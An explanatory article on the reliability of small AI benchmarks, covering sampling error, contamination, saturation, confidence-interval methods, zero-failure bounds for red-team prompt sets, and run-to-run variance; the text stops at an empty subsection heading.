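# How far small AI benchmarks can be trusted, and how their questions are protected from contamination

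## What a benchmark score measures and how it can mislead

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI models. Its builders collect a fixed set of questions, decide what counts as a correct answer, and give each model a score, usually the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Developers cite these scores when they announce new models, and companies and regulators use them to help decide what to deploy or restrict. Results can also affect the whole field. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), weak results on a speech-recognition benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long slump in AI funding, which ended in 2012 when a neural network won on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark.

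Suppose two models take the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest whose published problems have become a common test for AI. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets two papers a year, each with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On the 30 questions from one year, the first model gets 24 right and the second gets 27. A reader wants to know whether the second model is better at mathematics.

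The 30 problems are the test set, each problem is a question, and 24 and 27 are the scores. In tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a job step by step, a single question can be a full day's programming task. The second model solved three more of these questions on this occasion. Readers usually want to know whether it would also solve more questions of this kind, which these scores alone don't establish.

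In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named two ways to read a benchmark score. In NIST's *New Report*, "benchmark accuracy" means performance on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" means performance across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be included in the test. NIST analyzed 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It noted that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the same data don't show which has the higher generalized accuracy.

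Deciding which other questions an exam score applies to takes judgment, however much data the exam provides. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on newly held mathematics contests. On the 2025 AIME, xAI's Grok 4 beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 90.8% to 87.5%. On that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs, Gemini scored 13.3 points out of 42 and Grok scored 5.0. The Olympiad has only six problems and the AIME gap amounts to a single question, so neither result is strong evidence of which model is better. Still, a reader who treated the AIME ranking as a ranking in mathematics generally would not have expected the order to reverse on the Olympiad.

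### Sampling error and contamination

Two quite different errors can separate a score from the truth about questions of this kind.

Sampling error arises because a test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. If examiners drew 30 problems at random from a very large pool of AIME-style problems, a model able to solve 85% of the pool would score 24 or lower on about 29% of such exams and 27 or higher on about 32%. The same model could therefore earn either of the scores in the example, depending on which problems the examiners drew. Two models that take the same exam share part of this luck, which makes comparing them somewhat easier. Sampling error can raise or lower a score, and it shrinks as the test grows. On 3,000 problems, the same model would nearly always score within two percentage points of 85%.

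Contamination is a model's exposure to the test questions, their answers or close copies of them, before or during the test. A model may have seen this material in its training data, much of which comes from the internet, or may find the answers online during the test. When exposure helps, it causes a systematic error. Scores shift upward, and adding more questions that leaked in the same way does not correct them.

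A model that can solve 60% of fresh problems but remembers the answers to half of a test will score 80% on average. On a 30-question test, its score might range from the high 60s to the low 90s. On a 3,000-question test, with half the answers still remembered, it will nearly always score within two points of 80%. The larger test gives a much more precise score, but still overstates the model's ability to solve fresh problems by about 20 points.

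Contamination can change scores enough to matter in the opening example. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models did better on the older, widely published exam than this comparison predicted, often by 10 to 20 percentage points. On a 30-question exam, that is three to six questions, and the two models that scored 24 and 27 are only three apart. Contamination is a likelier explanation than one year's problems happening to suit models better than people, because the same comparison for a less famous contest, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), produced a much smaller discrepancy.

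A model can score 27 because it was lucky, had already seen the questions, or is good at contest problems, and the score alone doesn't show which. More questions reduce sampling error and unseen questions prevent contamination, but high-quality unseen questions are hard to find.

### Why the hardest tests are small

Older benchmarks often have thousands of questions, but many of them are now too easy to separate the best models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, describe a shift toward specialized tests that often have only tens or hundreds of questions per task, because their very carefully checked answers are expensive to produce. One of their examples is CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labeled and experienced attorneys reviewed. It cost an estimated $2 million, or roughly $4,000 per contract.

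Few people can write questions at the edge of human knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created, has 2,500 questions, many for a test of this difficulty. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed, competing for a $500,000 prize pool, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's own FrontierMath is much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem would take a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest would take several days. Checking such questions is also expensive, and errors still get through. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the original FrontierMath problems, but in June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of them, correcting 135 and removing 12.

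Contests such as the AIME give AI researchers free questions, but only as often as the contests take place. Balunovic and colleagues gathered 162 problems from seven competitions and observe that few annual contests are still hard enough to be useful.

The main obstacle with agents is time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those, relying on estimates for the rest. The best estimate of the task length at which Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time was a little over five hours, with an upper bound 2.3 times as high.

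Running the models also takes time, typically at least one to two weeks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in total, followed by human review of suspicious successes. By May 2026 METR was warning that the suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November it added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's own account of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

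Interactive puzzles have similar limits. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a test made of small games, or "environments", whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. The foundation set up an in-house game studio to build them and had ten members of the public try each one. Testing one strong model on the full evaluation set can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as a typical person.

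| Test set | What one question is | Number of questions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | A contest problem with a whole-number answer | 30 a year | Balunovic and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-3 | A puzzle game without instructions | 135 | ARC Prize Foundation |
| METR's January 2026 suite | A software, machine-learning or cybersecurity task | 228 | METR |
| FrontierMath | An advanced mathematics problem | 338 | Epoch AI |
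| SWE-bench Verified | A repair to a real software project | 500 | Bowyer and colleagues |
| Humanity's Last Exam | An expert-written academic question | 2,500 | Epoch AI |

### Hiding questions leaves fewer of them

Benchmark builders can limit contamination by controlling who sees the questions. A public set can be downloaded by anyone. A semi-private set is unpublished, but the tester sends its questions to outside companies' models during testing, which leaves some risk that the questions could leak. A private set is hidden from both the public and the developer of the tested model.

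ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public environments, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The ARC Prize Foundation never reports public-set scores on its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. The questions of Humanity's Last Exam are public, but Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, describes an additional private set for checking whether models have become too closely fitted to the public one. In July 2026, NIST launched a testing program that relies on data kept from model developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

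Whether a question set is private can depend on whose model is being tested. The public can see only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI owns the 300 questions it commissioned and can see both the problems and the solutions for all but 50 of them. For an OpenAI model, only the part that Epoch AI holds back can be used to check for contamination.

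Only a small part of FrontierMath is held out from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* covers an evaluation made before the June 2026 revision of the benchmark. In Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen, the reverse of what contamination would produce. In the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 whose solutions it lacked. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The 30-point gap in Tier 4 is the difference between solving 7 problems out of 28 and 11 out of 20, and samples this small are not enough to detect moderate contamination or rule it out.

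Replacing old questions with new ones can also leave a benchmark with few questions. A contest held last week is almost certainly absent from a model's training data, but it may contain only 30 questions, and some of those may not be new. Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME had already appeared online in similar form, so excluding them would have left 22. The 8 were mostly easier problems, and the researchers concluded that they did not affect the overall results.

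Secrecy also makes results harder for outsiders to check, an objection Balunovic and colleagues raise against private benchmarks in general. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use* notes that ARC-AGI-3 results for individual environments are available only for the 25 public ones. Outsiders can therefore compare models on the hidden sets only by their total scores.

### Saturation

A test can also stop being useful because models have become too good at it. It is saturated when the best models' scores are so similar, and so near the maximum, that they no longer distinguish the models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models are equally hard to tell apart but their scores are not close to the maximum. A stagnant test may become informative again when a better kind of model arrives.

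The AIME was already close to saturation in 2025. Balunovic and colleagues found that two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the freely downloadable GPT-OSS-120B, scored 95.0% and 90.0% on that year's exam, an average difference of one and a half questions over four attempts. Near the ceiling, only the few hardest questions still help show which model is better, so a test of 30 questions works like a much smaller one.

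Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and classed 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. That count depends heavily on how they measured uncertainty. They treated each test as having far fewer questions than it does (2,500 would count as 50) to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. When they used the full sizes instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. They also found that larger test sets tend to be less saturated, partly because their measure compares the gap between top models with an uncertainty that falls as questions are added. The four private benchmarks in the sample were about as saturated as the public ones, but four is too few to show whether secrecy helps.

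## How precisely a few questions can measure one model

Estimating the sampling error of a score requires the score, the number of questions, and an assumption about where the questions came from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explicitly states the usual assumption, which is that the questions in a test are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For the AIME, that population might be every problem the examiners could have set. A model's true accuracy, p, is then the probability that it correctly answers a question drawn at random from the population, and its test score is an estimate of p.

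### The standard error of a score

Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. A randomly picked question produces a 1 with probability p, so the average result is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

If each pick is independent of the others, the variances add up, and the number of right answers on n questions has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is this number divided by n. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

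standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The formula holds even though some questions are harder than others, because p(1 − p) already includes the variation from picking easy or hard questions. But it assumes that each question is picked independently. Questions that share a source, such as several about one passage of text, provide less information than the same number of independent questions.

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate it with the score. If a model answers 24 of 30 questions correctly, its score is 0.8 and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points.

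The next step uses the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent draws approximately follows the bell-shaped normal curve. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. This gives the usual 95% confidence interval:

score ± 1.96 × standard error

If a model answers 24 of 30 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 66% to 94%. The 95% describes the method, not this particular exam. If an evaluator computed an interval from each of many exams, about 95% of the intervals should contain the model's true accuracy.

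Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many questions, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, n. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, a margin of 5 points either way takes about 250 questions, 3 points takes about 680, and 1 point takes more than 6,000. The margin is widest for a model that gets half the questions right, where it is roughly 1/√n, or 18 points on 30 questions and 10 points on 100.

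Some tests give partial credit, so an answer can earn 0.5. For these tests, Miller replaces p(1 − p) with the variance of the question scores. The right-or-wrong formula would tend to make the interval too wide.

Miller recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions beside every score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16% used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results.

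### Where the usual interval breaks down

The usual interval is misleading when a model scores 0% or 100%, because its width shrinks to zero. If a model answers all 10 questions correctly, for example, the standard error is √(1 × 0 / 10) = 0 and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 10 correct answers can't prove that the model never makes mistakes.

For scores near 0% or 100%, the interval can extend beyond the possible range. A score of 8 out of 10 gives an interval of 55% to 105%. On a 30-question test, every score from 27 to 29 has an upper limit above 100%.

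Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in results from real models. One of their examples is a 20-question test in which agents spell out strings of letters with 26 tools, one for each letter. Another is the second 2025 AIME exam.

The problem goes beyond these odd-looking results. The formula uses the score to estimate the standard error, so a lucky score also makes the test look more precise than it is. A model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 21% chance of getting everything right on a 30-question test, and the resulting interval, 100% to 100%, misses the true accuracy. Across all possible scores, the usual interval contains this model's true accuracy only 78% of the time.

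### Three better intervals

Statisticians have long had formulas for this problem. In the ones below, s is the score as a fraction, k is the number of right answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96.

**The Wilson interval**, published in 1927, tries out every possible value of p. It keeps a value if the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error which that value of p would produce and not the one estimated from the score. The values that pass are those for which |s − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

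[ s + z²/(2n) ± z√( s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The center of this interval is (k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), which is close to the score the model would have if it had answered four extra questions and got two right. This adjustment moves extreme scores toward 50%, by a lot when n is 10 and by almost nothing when n is 1,000.

**The Clopper-Pearson interval**, from 1934, does without the normal curve. It works directly with the binomial distribution, which gives the exact chance of each possible number of right answers. The lower end is the value of p at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of getting k or more right. The upper end is the value at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of getting k or fewer right. Written with B(q; a, b), the point below which a fraction q of a Beta(a, b) distribution lies, the ends are:

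lower = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1)
upper = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

The lower end is 0 when k = 0, and the upper end is 1 when k = n. Intervals built this way are guaranteed to contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is, but they are usually wider than they need to be.

**The Beta-posterior interval** is Bayesian: it starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each value of p was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, the updated distribution is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). Cutting 2.5% from each end leaves the interval:

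lower = B(0.025; k + 1, n − k + 1)
upper = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k + 1)

Given the prior and the results, p has a 95% chance of lying inside a 95% Bayesian interval. Many people wrongly interpret ordinary confidence intervals this way. The same posterior distribution can be used to calculate other probabilities. For example, after 24 right answers out of 30, the chance that the true accuracy is above 70% is about 87%.

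| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% | 44% to 97% | 48% to 94% |
| 24 of 30 | 66% to 94% | 63% to 90% | 61% to 92% | 63% to 90% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | 0% to 17% | 0% to 16% |
| 158 of 198 (80%) | 74% to 85% | 74% to 85% | 74% to 85% | 74% to 85% |
| 400 of 500 (80%) | 76% to 84% | 76% to 83% | 76% to 83% | 76% to 83% |

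For a score of 24 out of 30, the usual interval and the Wilson interval are about equally wide, but the usual one is centered too high. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, the choice of method hardly matters for a score of 80%.

No method makes a small test precise. A model that gets 8 out of 10 questions right could plausibly fail half the time or almost never. In the AIME example, the Wilson interval for 27 out of 30 is 74% to 97%. This overlaps heavily with the interval for 24 out of 30, although overlap alone doesn't determine which model is better.

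### What zero failures can rule out

In safety tests, a model often complies with none of the n harmful requests it receives. This result puts an upper limit on the model's likely failure rate, but it does not show that the rate is zero.

Suppose the model's true failure rate is f. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is large, a clean result would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual cutoff is the value of f at which that luck has a 5% chance:

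f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 20 trials without a failure, the exact limit is 14% and the shortcut gives 15%. The Clopper-Pearson figure of 17% in the table is higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has had no complications so far. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Eypasch and colleagues urged them in 1995 to report an upper limit for complications that have not yet occurred.

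*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to eight collections of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%. For 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest collection, the limit is 0.14%, or about 1,400 failures per million similar requests.

Existing tests can catch uncommon failures but will often miss rare ones. A model that fails on average once in every 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of getting through StrongREJECT, a collection of 313 prompts, without a single failure. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight collections contains. For a model that fails once in 100 prompts, 299 are enough, and seven of the eight collections are at least that large.

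A clean result also can't show that a model ever fails. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval stays at zero until the tester sees at least one harmful answer. Twenty clean trials are consistent with a model that never fails and with one that fails 10% of the time, although the second would have only a 12% chance of passing all 20.

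All these limits assume that the trials are independent and that the test prompts resemble the ones that matter. Twenty rewordings of one request are much weaker evidence than 20 different requests. People trying to misuse a model may also look for weaknesses the testers never thought of, which no calculation from the test results can cover.

The rule of three also applies to perfect scores. A model that gets 30 out of 30 could still be wrong on about one in 10 of the wider population of questions. This is one reason a nearly saturated test is a poor measure of how reliable the best models are.

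### How the methods perform in simulations

To check whether a method's intervals contain a model's true accuracy as often as they should, researchers need to know that accuracy. They never know it for a real model, but they can simulate tests of invented models whose accuracy they choose.

Bowyer and colleagues picked 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 tests in all. They then computed intervals by each method and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

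Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. The Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals contained it about as often as they should at every size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly. To bootstrap a score, an evaluator draws thousands of new tests from the questions the model has already answered, allowing repeats, and measures how much the score varies between them. This fails on small tests because if the model got every question right, the score on every redrawn test will also be perfect, and the interval again has zero width.

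The simulation gave the Bayesian method an advantage because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the method assumes as its prior. They therefore repeated the simulation with models whose accuracies clustered around high, middling or low values. The Bayesian intervals became too wide on small tests, but this problem shrank as the number of questions grew. Their coverage generally remained at least as good as that of the usual intervals.

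*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) presents evalstats, a free software package that chooses statistical methods for small AI tests. To decide which methods it should use for right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo ran a larger comparison of 11 methods on tests of 15 to 100 questions, with 12 true accuracies from 2% to 98%.

The usual interval contained the true accuracy 69% of the time with 15 questions, 80% with 30 and 91% with 100. Wilson intervals contained it 95% or 96% of the time throughout. The usual interval did even worse here than in the earlier simulation, probably because seven of Arawjo's 12 accuracies lie within 10 points of 0% or 100%, where the method is weakest. In their worst cases, the usual interval contained the true accuracy only 17% of the time, Wilson 91% and Clopper-Pearson 95%.

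Arawjo also drew small samples from real models' results on large benchmarks, treating the score on the full benchmark as the true score. The usual interval did better in this trial, containing the true score 85% of the time with 15 questions and 95% with 100. Wilson intervals again contained it about 96% of the time. The usual interval therefore fails at 15 questions in both the simulation and this trial, but its failure at 100 depends on which accuracies the simulation includes.

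The evalstats package uses the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score, whatever the size of the test. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 questions, and the package reports no statistics for fewer than 15. That cutoff is partly a judgment call, since the Wilson interval doesn't suddenly fail below 15 questions. A tester who needs guaranteed coverage, not just good average coverage, has a reason to prefer Clopper-Pearson, for example when setting a safety limit. Its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's in Arawjo's simulations.

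Miller recommends the central limit theorem for tests with "a large number of questions", without saying how many that is, and considers bootstrapping unnecessary in ordinary cases. This advice seems to conflict with the results above, but it is right for benchmarks with thousands of questions and scores well away from 0% and 100%, and Bowyer and colleagues agree. HumanEval, which Miller uses as an example, has 164 programming problems, which puts it between small benchmarks and those with thousands of questions. For a model that solves 137 of them, the usual interval is 78% to 89% and the Wilson interval is 77% to 88%.

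Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a number of questions above which the usual interval becomes safe, because the answer depends on the case. It depends partly on how many questions the model got wrong, or right if that number is smaller. A model that scores 499 out of 500 gives only one mistake from which to estimate its error rate. The upper limit for its true error rate is 0.6% with the usual interval and 1.1% with the Wilson interval. As AI models improve, more of their scores will be this close to perfect, even on large tests. The Wilson interval takes one line of code and works just as well on large tests, so there is little reason to use the usual one for a published score.

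### Whether a fixed test set needs an interval

Some people would object that a score has no sampling error when the model has answered every question on the test. For example, the 2025 AIME had 30 problems. If a model attempted all of them and solved 24, its score is 80%, and no questions were left out.

Mathematically, the objection holds if the claim is only about those 30 problems. For a sample of n questions from a finite pool of N, survey statisticians multiply the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). If the pool has 60 questions and the test uses 30, the standard error shrinks by about 29%. If the test uses the entire pool, the standard error is zero. The only uncertainty left is run-to-run variation, since the model might answer differently a second time.

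Sometimes a claim about the fixed questions is enough. A company might keep a list of 40 tasks that its software must always handle and run a new model on the list before switching to it. If the model fails three of them, the company knows which three to look into without having to treat the 40 as a sample from a larger population of tasks.

Most published scores, however, are meant to show readers how the model would do on other problems, so it matters that the examiners could have chosen different questions.

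NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It found that the two need different intervals. An interval from the simple formula is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy, so an evaluator has to say which claim the score is meant to support.

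### Real test questions are rarely a random sample

A claim about a capability needs an interval, but the interval relies on Miller's assumption that the questions were selected at random, and few benchmarks come close to meeting it. Bean and colleagues found that only 7% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling for all their questions, and another 10% used it for some. About 12% relied entirely on convenience sampling, or whatever questions were readily available.

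The AIME is one of their examples of what can go wrong. Contestants may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these problems may be a poor guide to how it handles similar problems with larger numbers. The Wilson interval for 24 out of 30 describes uncertainty about other AIME-style problems with the same convenient numbers, and doesn't account for how those problems differ from mathematics in general.

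The right population of prompts also depends on who is using the score. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues argue in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that a benchmark's prompts are generally not a random sample of any real-world use, and that the relevant mix of prompts varies by use. A law firm and a software company could need different predictions from the same score, even if the interval around it is very narrow.

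Treating a score as a measure of performance on a task requires more than random selection of questions. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists three statistical conditions: the questions should be independent draws or at least a representative sample, the test set should be independent of the models that take it, and there should be enough questions. Interval formulas address the third condition. Contamination violates the second, which the formulas do not detect.

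A simple interval can be too narrow. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, especially with agents. It is safest to treat the interval as a minimum. The Wilson interval for 24 correct answers out of 30 is 28 points wide, so the real uncertainty about the model's ability is at least that large and probably larger.

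Test builders can address the selection problem before they write any questions. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the full range of tasks a test is meant to cover, then sampling from it at random or in fixed proportions from each part. They argue that a small test set built this way can measure a capability better than a larger one assembled from whatever was available.

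## What changes when an evaluation is run again

The intervals in the previous section all come from running a test once. An evaluator can also run it again and see how much the score changes. What the evaluator learns depends on what differs between the runs.

The evaluator of the model that solved 24 of 30 AIME problems could give it the same problems the next day. A second laboratory could give it those problems using its own software and computers. Either could instead wait for the MAA's next 30 problems or use a contest by other authors, such as HMMT.

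| Replication | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|
| Same questions, same setup | Run-to-run variation |
| Same questions, another laboratory or setup | Effects of the prompts, software, hardware, time limits and grading |
| New questions, same authors | Luck in which questions the authors picked, and contamination or tuning that helped only on the old ones |
| New questions, independent authors | Habits of the first authors, such as a favorite style of problem |

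The errors add up from one row of the table to the next. If two laboratories' scores differ by two points, run-to-run variation may explain the whole difference. Nobody can tell without first measuring how much the score varies when one laboratory repeats the evaluation.

Running an evaluation again with the same questions does not reveal which ones are faulty. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong every time, in every laboratory. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test for coding agents, are broken, and it took a detailed audit to find this out.

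### Two sources of variance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Let x be the chance that the model answers a given question correctly on one attempt. This chance might be 0.95 for an easy question and 0.1 for a hard one. The model's true accuracy, p, is the average of x over the whole population of questions.

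The result of a single attempt then varies for two reasons. The evaluator may have picked an easy or a hard question, which contributes the variance of x. Once the question is fixed, the answer is still a weighted coin flip, which contributes x(1 − x). Averaged over all questions, the two parts add up to the total from the previous section:

Var(x) + average of x(1 − x) = p(1 − p)

If the model answers each of n questions K times and the evaluator averages the results, only the second part shrinks:

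variance of the score = [ Var(x) + (average of x(1 − x)) / K ] / n

Miller works through a case in which difficulty is spread evenly, so that x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The variance of x is then 1/12, the average of x(1 − x) is 1/6, and the total is 1/4. With K answers per question, the total becomes 1/12 + 1/(6K), which is the original 1/4 multiplied by

(1 + 2/K) / 3

Two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six cut it by five-ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

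On a 30-question exam of this kind, the standard error is 9.1 points with one answer per question and 6.5 points with four. No number of reruns can bring it below 5.3 points, which is the standard error of an exam three times as long, with 90 questions answered once each. For a fixed number of attempts, adding new questions reduces the error more than repeating old ones. With 120 attempts, the standard error is 6.5 points for 30 questions answered four times each and 4.6 points for 120 questions answered once each.

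Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which rerunning a test adds no information. Two models take a test of 100 true-or-false questions, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52 every time they take the test. Across fresh sets of 100 such questions, each model's number of right answers would have a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better.

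A small test remains small however many times it is rerun. In Miller's example, running a 30-question exam 64 times produces 1,920 answers. Putting them all into the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.1 points, but the correct figure is 5.4. Wang found a related mistake in the published confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for agents. Its builders based them only on variation between runs, so the intervals describe accuracy on those tasks alone.

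Evaluators can make a model's answers less random by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how often it departs from its most likely next word. Miller advises against doing this just to steady a score. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and x, its chance of answering a question correctly, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every x becomes 0 or 1. Its answers no longer vary between runs, but the variance of x triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, and reruns can no longer reduce any of it. Wang found a similar trade-off in comparisons of real models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total was nearly the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but the choice of questions accounted for more of it at 0.2.

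### Measured variation between runs

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, 40 problems from the 2023 AMC (another MAA contest) and the larger MATH-500. They changed only the random seed, which determines a model's random choices, between runs. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the AIME and 13 on the AMC. The paper calls this a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can't exceed about 9 points, so the higher figures are probably the gap between the best and worst runs. In a later round of ten runs per model, most standard deviations were between 3 and 7 points on the 2024 AIME and below 2 on MATH-500.

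The researchers recommend at least ten runs for tests this small. Some developers do more, such as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which reports averages over 64. The researchers' numbers give a rough idea of what ten runs achieve. DeepSeek's smallest R1-Distill model averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. With 30 questions, the simple formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for a single run. Removing the run-to-run variation leaves about 6.7 points from the choice of questions. Averaging ten runs therefore reduces the standard error from 8.3 points to about 6.9. The average is a fairly precise measure of how well the model does on those 30 problems, but the extra runs add little information about how it would do on others.

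Run-to-run variation has to shrink as scores approach 100%, so today's best models vary less on the AIME than these models did. A model that averages 95% on 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above 4 points between runs. Scores on harder tests still vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, from three models in two agent programs. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from one run each, and Bjarnason and colleagues warn that some of these may be noise.

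An evaluator with only a few runs can still measure this variation well by keeping the result of every question. Wang compared two ways to estimate it from five simulated runs of a 100-question test. The first used only the five total scores. The second measured how much the answers to each question varied, then averaged that over the questions. The variance of the first estimate was about 500 times larger than that of the second.

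Reruns are much more useful for comparing two models than for measuring one. When two models answer the same questions, a hard question tends to lower both scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared effect. It doesn't remove the random variation in each model's answers. Wang measured both sources of variation for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run variation was usually larger. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers.

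Wang estimates that two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems must differ by 11 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance if the evaluator treats their scores as unrelated. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come only from tests that grade answers as correct or incorrect, and the calculations don't adjust for questions that share a source.

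### The same questions in another setup

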